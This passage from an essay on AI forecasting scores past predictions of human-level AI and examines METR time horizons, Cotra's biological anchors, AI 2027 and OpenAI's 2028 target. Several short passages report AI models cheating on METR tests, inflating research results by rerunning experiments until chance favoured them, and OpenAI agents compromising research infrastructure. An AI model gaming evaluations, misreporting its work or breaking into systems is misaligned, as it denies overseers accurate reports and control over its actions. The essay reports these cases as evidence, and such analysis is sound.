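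Still, people sometimes identify the problem at the time, as Bar-Hillel did for translation and the 1976 planners did for fusion. Forecasters can check whether performance has improved steadily under conditions the builders did not choose. Translation programs passed that check by 2016 but not in 1954.

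## How forecasts of human-level AI have fared

People have been forecasting dates for human-level AI since 1950, five years before Bhabha gave one for fusion power. Human-level AI here means a machine that can do every kind of work at least as well as people do, and nobody has built one. Language models outdo most people at a great deal of mental work, but no machine can walk into a half-built house and install the wiring. When a forecast date for human-level AI has passed, we therefore know only the forecast's minimum error so far, but we can score many forecasts about parts of the goal, such as chess and mathematics.

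### From Turing to Michie

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether people could tell them from humans in a typed conversation. He expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute test. He also estimated that the machine would need about 10⁹ bits of memory. Many home computers had that much by 2000, but no program could yet do as well on the test as he had predicted.

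It is debatable when a machine first passed Turing's test. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with shaky English fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. Turing made his forecast in 1950 with a 50-year horizon, and the 30% rule allows an error of 15 years, which extends the deadline to 2015. His forecast is therefore right if the 2014 chatbot passed the test, and wrong if GPT-4 was the first to pass.

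The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists several forecasts by AI pioneers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year the British statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine cleverer than any human by the end of the century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to have humanlike abilities by about 2010, based on the growth of computing power.

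| Forecast | Target | Year named | Arrival | Temporal error | 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Fooling questioners 30% of the time | 2000 | 2014 or 2024 | +14 or +24 | right or wrong |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | World chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | +29 | wrong |
| Simon, 1965 | Any work a man can do | 1985 | not yet | at least +41 | wrong |
| Good, 1965 | A machine cleverer than any human | 2000 | not yet | at least +26 | wrong |
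| Moravec, 1988 | Humanlike abilities | 2010 | not yet | at least +16 | wrong |

The website lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so they are a biased sample of what AI researchers expected. It also includes a 1970 magazine quotation in which Marvin Minsky of MIT promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky later said the reporter had misquoted him.

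In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of them thought something like human-level AI would take 50 years or more. Those 50 years ended in 2022, so the majority was right, although "50 years or more" is a much easier forecast to get right than a date. The RAND panel of 1964 was less cautious, and its forecast for a machine that could pass an IQ test was at least 33 years too early.

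### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to replace the famous quotations with a larger collection of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the middle of the range if the forecaster gave one.

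Forecasts fifty years apart were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two jokes about AI forecasters. The first, that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, was false. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan could be estimated named a year within five years of their expected death. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, had some truth in it. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference.

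Four years later Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. An expert who gave reasons was therefore counted with the non-experts, while the journalist who had quoted Minsky was counted with the experts. Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong recounted using better categories:

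| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table does not show that any group was more accurate. People who work on general AI probably chose it partly because they thought it was achievable soon.

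A forecast's resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence against it than it looks. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1965 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2011 points to 2031 and may still be right, even though the two look the same on a graph of waiting times. If people keep saying "twenty years", some of them will eventually be correct, but this won't show that they knew more than the others.

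Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument still holds despite the spreadsheet error. People become good at judgements when they soon find out whether they were right, as oncologists do, but AI forecasters almost never find out. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished hard work, whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from new insights, which nobody can schedule. Forecasts based on computing power, like Moravec's, assume that only hard work remains.

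### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid the bias towards people who like making predictions in public. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of specialists when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of this. The mean was 2081, because a few people named years in the distant future. A group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave a later median of 2050.

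The largest series began with the 2016 survey that included the translation question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published papers at two leading conferences in 2015, and that 21% replied. They asked about two versions of human-level AI. One was machines that could do, without help, "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, they told respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them.

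Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
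|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for AI that could do every task hardly moved for six years. A separate survey in late 2019 also gave 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

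Over the same year, the researchers' forecasts for 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The researchers already expected most of the tasks in less than ten years, so those dates could not move much earlier. Even so, the contrast suggests that they had become more optimistic about AI in general without working out which tasks AI would be able to do sooner.

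Forecasts on the website Metaculus changed even more. The median date for the first general AI moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters.

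*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, says it tried to limit this bias by paying respondents and not revealing the topic in the invitation. This probably helped, but the wording of the questions is a bigger problem.

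### Nearly the same question, 69 years apart

Jobs are made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could also do every job. Automating every occupation by a given year should therefore be at least as likely as automating every task by then. In all three surveys, however, researchers on average rated it much less likely. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

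Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about all occupations drew later dates than the question about tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about hard cases may have made the automation of all occupations seem further away. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and pictured employers actually replacing their staff.

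Asking for probabilities instead of years, an even smaller change, also had a large effect on the forecasts. Half the researchers received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. In 2023 the first group reached a 50% chance of machines doing every task in 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning the answers into a single curve takes further judgement calls.

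Inconsistent answers can reveal poor calibration before the predicted event happens. If the two questions describe the same event, the 2023 medians of 2047 and 2116 cannot both be good estimates, because at least one will be wrong by more than 34 years whenever the event happens. If researchers answered many such pairs of questions with similar gaps, both sets of medians could be well calibrated only if half the events happened by the earlier date and none happened between the two dates.

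The gap between the dates given under the two wordings means that at least one set is badly calibrated, and possibly both are. It suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and came up with one when asked. That is understandable, since publishing papers on computer vision, for example, gives little practice in forecasting the future of all human work. The gap does not show which wording is better, or whether human-level AI will come early or late.

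### Milestones that have come due

The survey items about particular tasks offer a better test because many of them now have outcomes. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. Six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, as expected if the medians were well calibrated. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. They correctly forecast 2023 as the year AI would write a good high-school history essay, and their date for translation was close.

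The 2022 group did far worse, although it had six more years of evidence. AI had reached nine milestones by June 2023, all before their median forecast dates. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so early. AI had reached some milestones before the survey began. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

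Part of this result comes from grading the forecasts so soon. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in June 2023 the only errors that could show up were forecasts that were too late. The eight surprises are better evidence, because in a calibrated set of 32 forecasts only about three events should ever arrive before their 10% dates. But the eight were not independent, since one product accounted for several of them.

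Alexander suspects that people pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable and keep using it. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later, half the shift that a constant waiting time would have produced. A researcher who always says "six years" will be right if asked six years before the event, but nearly six years off if asked a month before it.

The errors in mathematics were much larger. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals in 2066. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

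| Survey | Target | Year named | Temporal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | −40 |
| 2023 | Theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | −19 |
| 2023 | A problem like the Millennium Prize ones | 2050 | −24 |
| 2024 | A problem like the Millennium Prize ones | about 2054 | −28 |

All four forecasts fail the 30% rule. The last one, made less than two years before the event, was the most recent for that target and also the worst.

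More careful thought did not reliably bring forecasters into agreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, but another quarter gave it 30% or less. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

### One year ahead on benchmarks

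A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers can compare AI models. Around the start of 2025 a newsletter, the AI Digest, asked its readers and others to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of that year. The results for the 421 participants appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
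|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good, especially considering how far the scores moved. The participants did worse on questions where they had less data to extrapolate from. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

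Forecasts for 2026 have been much less accurate. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that August. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Most panel members also expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April 2026.

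Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Measuring progress in odds allows for this and for the ceiling at 100%. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40% during 2025, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 33. The same increase in odds over the next year would give 96% by the end of 2026, close to what happened.

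But this success depends on the starting point, and a forecaster could have defended more than one. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record to 24% while the AI Digest survey was still open. From there, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method gives 58% for the end of 2026.

Todd also published his scores in October, more than two months before many of the forecasts were due. By then, a forecast that was too low could have been proved wrong, while one that was too high might not have been. Scoring early can't explain an error of 62 percentage points on FrontierMath, but it may make the whole record look more one-sided than it is. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He was right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

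### From too early to too late

Almost all the well-known AI forecasts made before language models worked predicted dates that were too early, whereas most forecasts since about 2022 of what AI can do have predicted dates that were too late. The evidence for the two periods comes from different kinds of people, so it doesn't establish that experts overestimate a technology before a partial demonstration and underestimate it afterwards.

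Most early forecasts on record are bold claims by famous men, while most recent ones come from surveys, so the change is smaller when the same kind of source is compared. Bold public claims still tend to predict dates that are too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous website, tracks the most prominent ones, and four of the five it had settled by September had failed. These included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd is kinder to the heads of AI companies, estimating that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. Michie's poll shows that a survey could already produce late dates in 1972.

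Some of the change is probably real. The 2016 milestones, set before language models could do much, had about as many early errors as late ones when Alexander graded them. The errors in the 2022 milestones and the 2026 benchmark scores are mostly in one direction, and people answered those questions privately, with no obvious reason to skew their answers. The simplest explanation is that progress sped up and forecasters kept assuming the slower pace.

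### From benchmarks to dates for human-level AI

The 2025 benchmark forecasters had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI. A year of benchmark results gave almost no reason to prefer earlier or later dates, although the organisers note in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that the forecasters' accuracy might naively seem to support 2030. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

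Two people can agree about test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Erdil can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think they miss most of what makes work difficult. On RE-Bench, for example, a score of 1 matches the human experts who set the baseline, and AI passed that in 2025. But its problems are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. AI could therefore beat the experts on the test without being able to replace them at work.

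Human-level AI also has no agreed threshold, whereas a benchmark has a top score, as the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations shows. Forecasts about whole jobs would be the most useful evidence. *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that in 2016 researchers expected AI to be better than people at driving trucks by 2027, working in shops by 2031 and surgery by 2053. These jobs all involve the physical world, where AI has improved less than it has in mathematics. Under the 30% rule, the truck forecast is right if AI reaches that level between 2024 and 2030.

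## What the cases imply for forecasts of transformative AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed that AI counts as transformative if using it wherever it was profitable would raise the world economy's growth rate about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At 25% growth, an economy doubles in about three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, defines transformative AI more loosely as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focuses on AI that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

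Transformative AI has not arrived by either definition, and people disagree about whether today's AI is a partial version of it. If it is, it could help forecasters, as Sputnik did before the Moon landing, or mislead them, as the 1954 translations did.

### Is today's AI a partial solution?

AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, already do some of the work in Karnofsky's definition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports uneven results, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished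 models.

OpenAI's researchers wanted these tasks done, whereas the designers of the 1954 demonstration picked sentences their program could translate. But researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate could rise simply because they have learned what agents are good at. It could also understate progress if they give better agents harder work.

The other main evidence is a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, adds that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

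On the other side, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could make a discovery of its own by giving two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training AI. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which they then reported. Newer models still couldn't match the human method, even though their training data probably included the paper describing it. The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

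METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did real tasks to the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

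One explanation is that developers improve models by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that most tests of research ability also cover only narrow, checkable tasks. If skill at such tasks does not carry over to judgement, getting from today's AI to the target will require solving a problem that is still unsolved. Some researchers go further and call language models a dead end, according to The Decoder.

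But a problem can look fundamental until somebody solves it. Until recently, models hardly improved with practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports that three new models improved substantially over ten plays of a board game. A board game keeps score, so this result is only weak evidence about judgement. Still, the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought machine translation would need looked at least as far out of reach in 1960 as judgement does now.

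Today's AI is a partial demonstration, because it does some of what transformative AI would do, at lower performance. It is a better guide than the 1954 translator, because people use it on work its builders did not select, but a worse one than Sputnik, because nobody knows what level of performance would be transformative. Fusion in 1976 may be the closest match. Physicists then had machines that partly worked and a measure of performance to improve, but they did not know whether a larger machine would behave as they hoped.

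### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. Her method treats computation as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI explains in a summary. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. A common figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need somewhat more.
2. Estimate how much computation training would take. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain does roughly 10²⁴ operations while growing up. Repeating all of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates between these two, based on how much data large neural networks need.
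3. Forecast when a developer could pay for it, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

Her median date was about 2050. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years. Together, these trends would multiply what a developer can achieve by ten roughly every 2.6 years. The gap of 17 factors of ten between the human lifetime and evolution anchors therefore amounts to about 44 years, so the forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor.

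Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Others doubted the whole approach. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about the dispute, describes "Platt's law", the observation that people always forecast AI about 30 years ahead, as Cotra did. The coincidence does not show that any step was wrong, but someone using a method with this many adjustable inputs can easily end up with a date that already seemed reasonable.

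In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms but finds the method useful for setting limits on the date. This is a fair defence of a wide range, though not of the year 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and gave transformative AI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, partly because she now thought AI able to automate AI research would qualify.

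Moravec had also compared computers with brains, and his date of 2010 was too early. Quantum computing is the closest match among the five technologies, because Sevilla and Riedel combined a hardware trend with an estimate of the machine required. Theorists then cut that requirement by a factor of twenty in six years. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but she had no equivalent of the threshold theorem, which engineers can use to work out how reliable their hardware must be. The brain shows only that some machine of that size can think. Birds likewise showed that flight was possible, but not how powerful an engine an aeroplane would need.

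### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 forecast uses almost nothing except how long people have been trying. The target is AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. He started the count in 1956, when AI became a research field, and put the chance of success in the first year at about 1 in 300. Each year of failure lowers the chance slightly, by the modified version of Laplace's rule. After 64 years without success, the chance of success in the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 is

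1 − 363/379 = 4%

Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years. Because the number of AI researchers was growing quickly, this method counts more attempts in each future year. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

Repeating the simple calculation at the end of 2026 gives 1 − 369/379, or 2.6% by 2036. The estimate has fallen by more than a third in six years, even though AI learned to write software and prove famous theorems in that time, because the formula does not account for partial progress. The formula is inadequate on its own, and Davidson intended it as a starting point to which a forecaster would add other evidence.

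The same formula has a mixed record on earlier technologies. Applied to fusion from 1951, it gives an 80% chance that there would still be no power station in 2026, a much better forecast than most physicists made. Its forecast for powered flight was about 300 years too late because it leaves out the Wrights' glider and wind tunnel. Effort alone is a reasonable guide when a field has nothing that partly works, but AI now has systems that partly work. Davidson's more recent work models how AI might speed up its own development.

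### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. METR then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Nor does it mean that the model can do everything an office worker does in that time, because the tasks are self-contained and the professionals who were timed are new to them.

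*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. By 2026 the doubling time was closer to four months. To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon the target requires. Starting from 16 hours, the longest that METR's original tasks can measure reliably, the calculation looks like this:

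| Horizon required | Doublings | Wait, doubling every 4 months | Wait, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, used a faster version of this trend, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the company developing it early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. The authors called 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

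Nobody knows which row of the table is right. Kokotajlo cut his horizon requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

The measurements are also getting less reliable as the tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. In June METR could not settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success. At the current pace, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take a year and a half.

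The doubling time is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But equal doublings may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so these graphs can't show whether ability itself is growing exponentially.

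The most damaging objection is that time horizons projected from METR's data are too long for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these projections with the companies' own figures for real tasks. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the factor stayed at 33, it would delay a forecast by only 20 months, the time five doublings take. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons on real work are growing more slowly and the delay could be much longer.

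### How the *AI 2027* forecasts have moved

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By August they and Brendan Halstead put it at 70–90%. Meanwhile, their forecasts were moving earlier:

| Published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its AI coders | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
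| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 2027 (all the authors) |

The last change is the largest because the November milestone is harder. The change came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large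 by November below 4%.

They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but perhaps not by so much. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and at the low end AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts it as consistent with statements from the companies, which are hardly independent sources.

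Extrapolation worked for solar panels and for the 2016 forecast of machine translation. It failed for Clarke's Mars forecast, which extended a pace that depended on a temporary budget. The time-horizon forecasts will hold up, as Clarke's Moon date did, if the remaining work is mostly more of the same. They will fail, as fusion forecasts did, if judgement requires a new idea. The recent trend of doubling every four months also covers only a short period. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, when a trend is estimated from two yearly changes, the typical forecast error is nearly three times as large four years ahead as one year ahead.

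### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a programme timetable, like the 1976 fusion plan or the cancer institute's goal for 2015, because the people who set the date are also building the technology and raising money for it. They know more than outsiders about what is coming and have more reason to be optimistic.

OpenAI set an earlier goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published that month, announced that the company had met the goal by its own measurements. Such an intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the same account, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.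 That is compatible with "under human direction", but it shows how much the wording of the goal matters. OpenAI has not published a test that would settle whether it has met its 2028 goal of an automated researcher.

OpenAI announced both dates in the autumn of 2025. Under the 30% rule, the later date counts as correct if the automated researcher arrives between about mid-2027 and the end of 2028.

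A lack of money is less likely to delay this timetable than it was to delay fusion, but safety concerns might. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the chance that the work will be allowed to continue, as well as the chance that it will be funded. Someone who gives OpenAI a 60% chance of success if nobody stops the work, and a 70% chance that nobody does, should forecast a 42% chance of success. The dates that Lifland and colleagues published in November also assume no deliberate slowdown.

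### Money, feedback and AI that builds AI

AI differs from the five technologies in how its development is funded. Apollo depended on Congress, and a fusion company has no electricity to sell until its reactor works, but AI companies sell partial versions of what they are trying to build. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold yearly rate when he wrote in 2026. Revenue pays for more computation, which improves the models.

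This cannot go on for long, though. If the three leading companies' revenue grew eightfold each year from $30.4 billion in 2025, it would pass $15 trillion by the end of 2028, about half the size of the American economy. Unless AI has transformed the economy by then, the growth in spending will have to slow, and forecasts that rely on it should give later dates.

AI researchers also learn from their mistakes faster. A fusion physicist may wait a decade for the next large machine, and an oncologist several years for the results of a trial. An AI researcher can often try a new training idea on a small model within a day. But the largest training runs take months, and it can take years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

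The biggest difference is that AI may speed up its own development. Sputnik also sped up spaceflight, but by frightening Congress rather than by contributing to rocket design. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at the old pace. It would take five years at twice that pace, and a little over two if the pace started there and doubled every year. If progress accelerates like this, forecasters who disagree widely about how much work remains could be only a year or two apart on the date.

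The acceleration may also run into a limit. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot shorten, doing the rest of their work instantly only doubles the pace. OpenAI expects the supply of computation and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, but it was looking at the early stages.

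Evidence about the size of the speed-up is poor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite an April survey in which Anthropic's staff typically thought AI made them four times as fast at coding. METR had measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times in a study, but thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) warned that surveys of this kind are weak evidence, because the samples are small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data behind the whole debate is weaker than most people realise and want experiments to settle it.

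### Forecasts of catastrophe

Many people who forecast transformative AI also forecast its effects, including the chance that it kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Some parts of that scenario have already happened on a small scale, with AI acting against its developers' wishes. Models have cheated on METR's tests and inflated their own research results, and OpenAI's agents broke into systems they were not supposed to touch.

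These incidents do not show that AI could keep control against people trying to take it back. OpenAI noticed the break-in and shut down the service its agents were using. Forecasters have no measured quantity that is approaching a known danger level, and the problem of keeping much more capable systems under control is unsolved. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement. By the standards that separated good forecasts from bad in the five cases, probabilities of catastrophe are closer to Fermi's "remote possibility" than to Clarke's date for the Moon landing.

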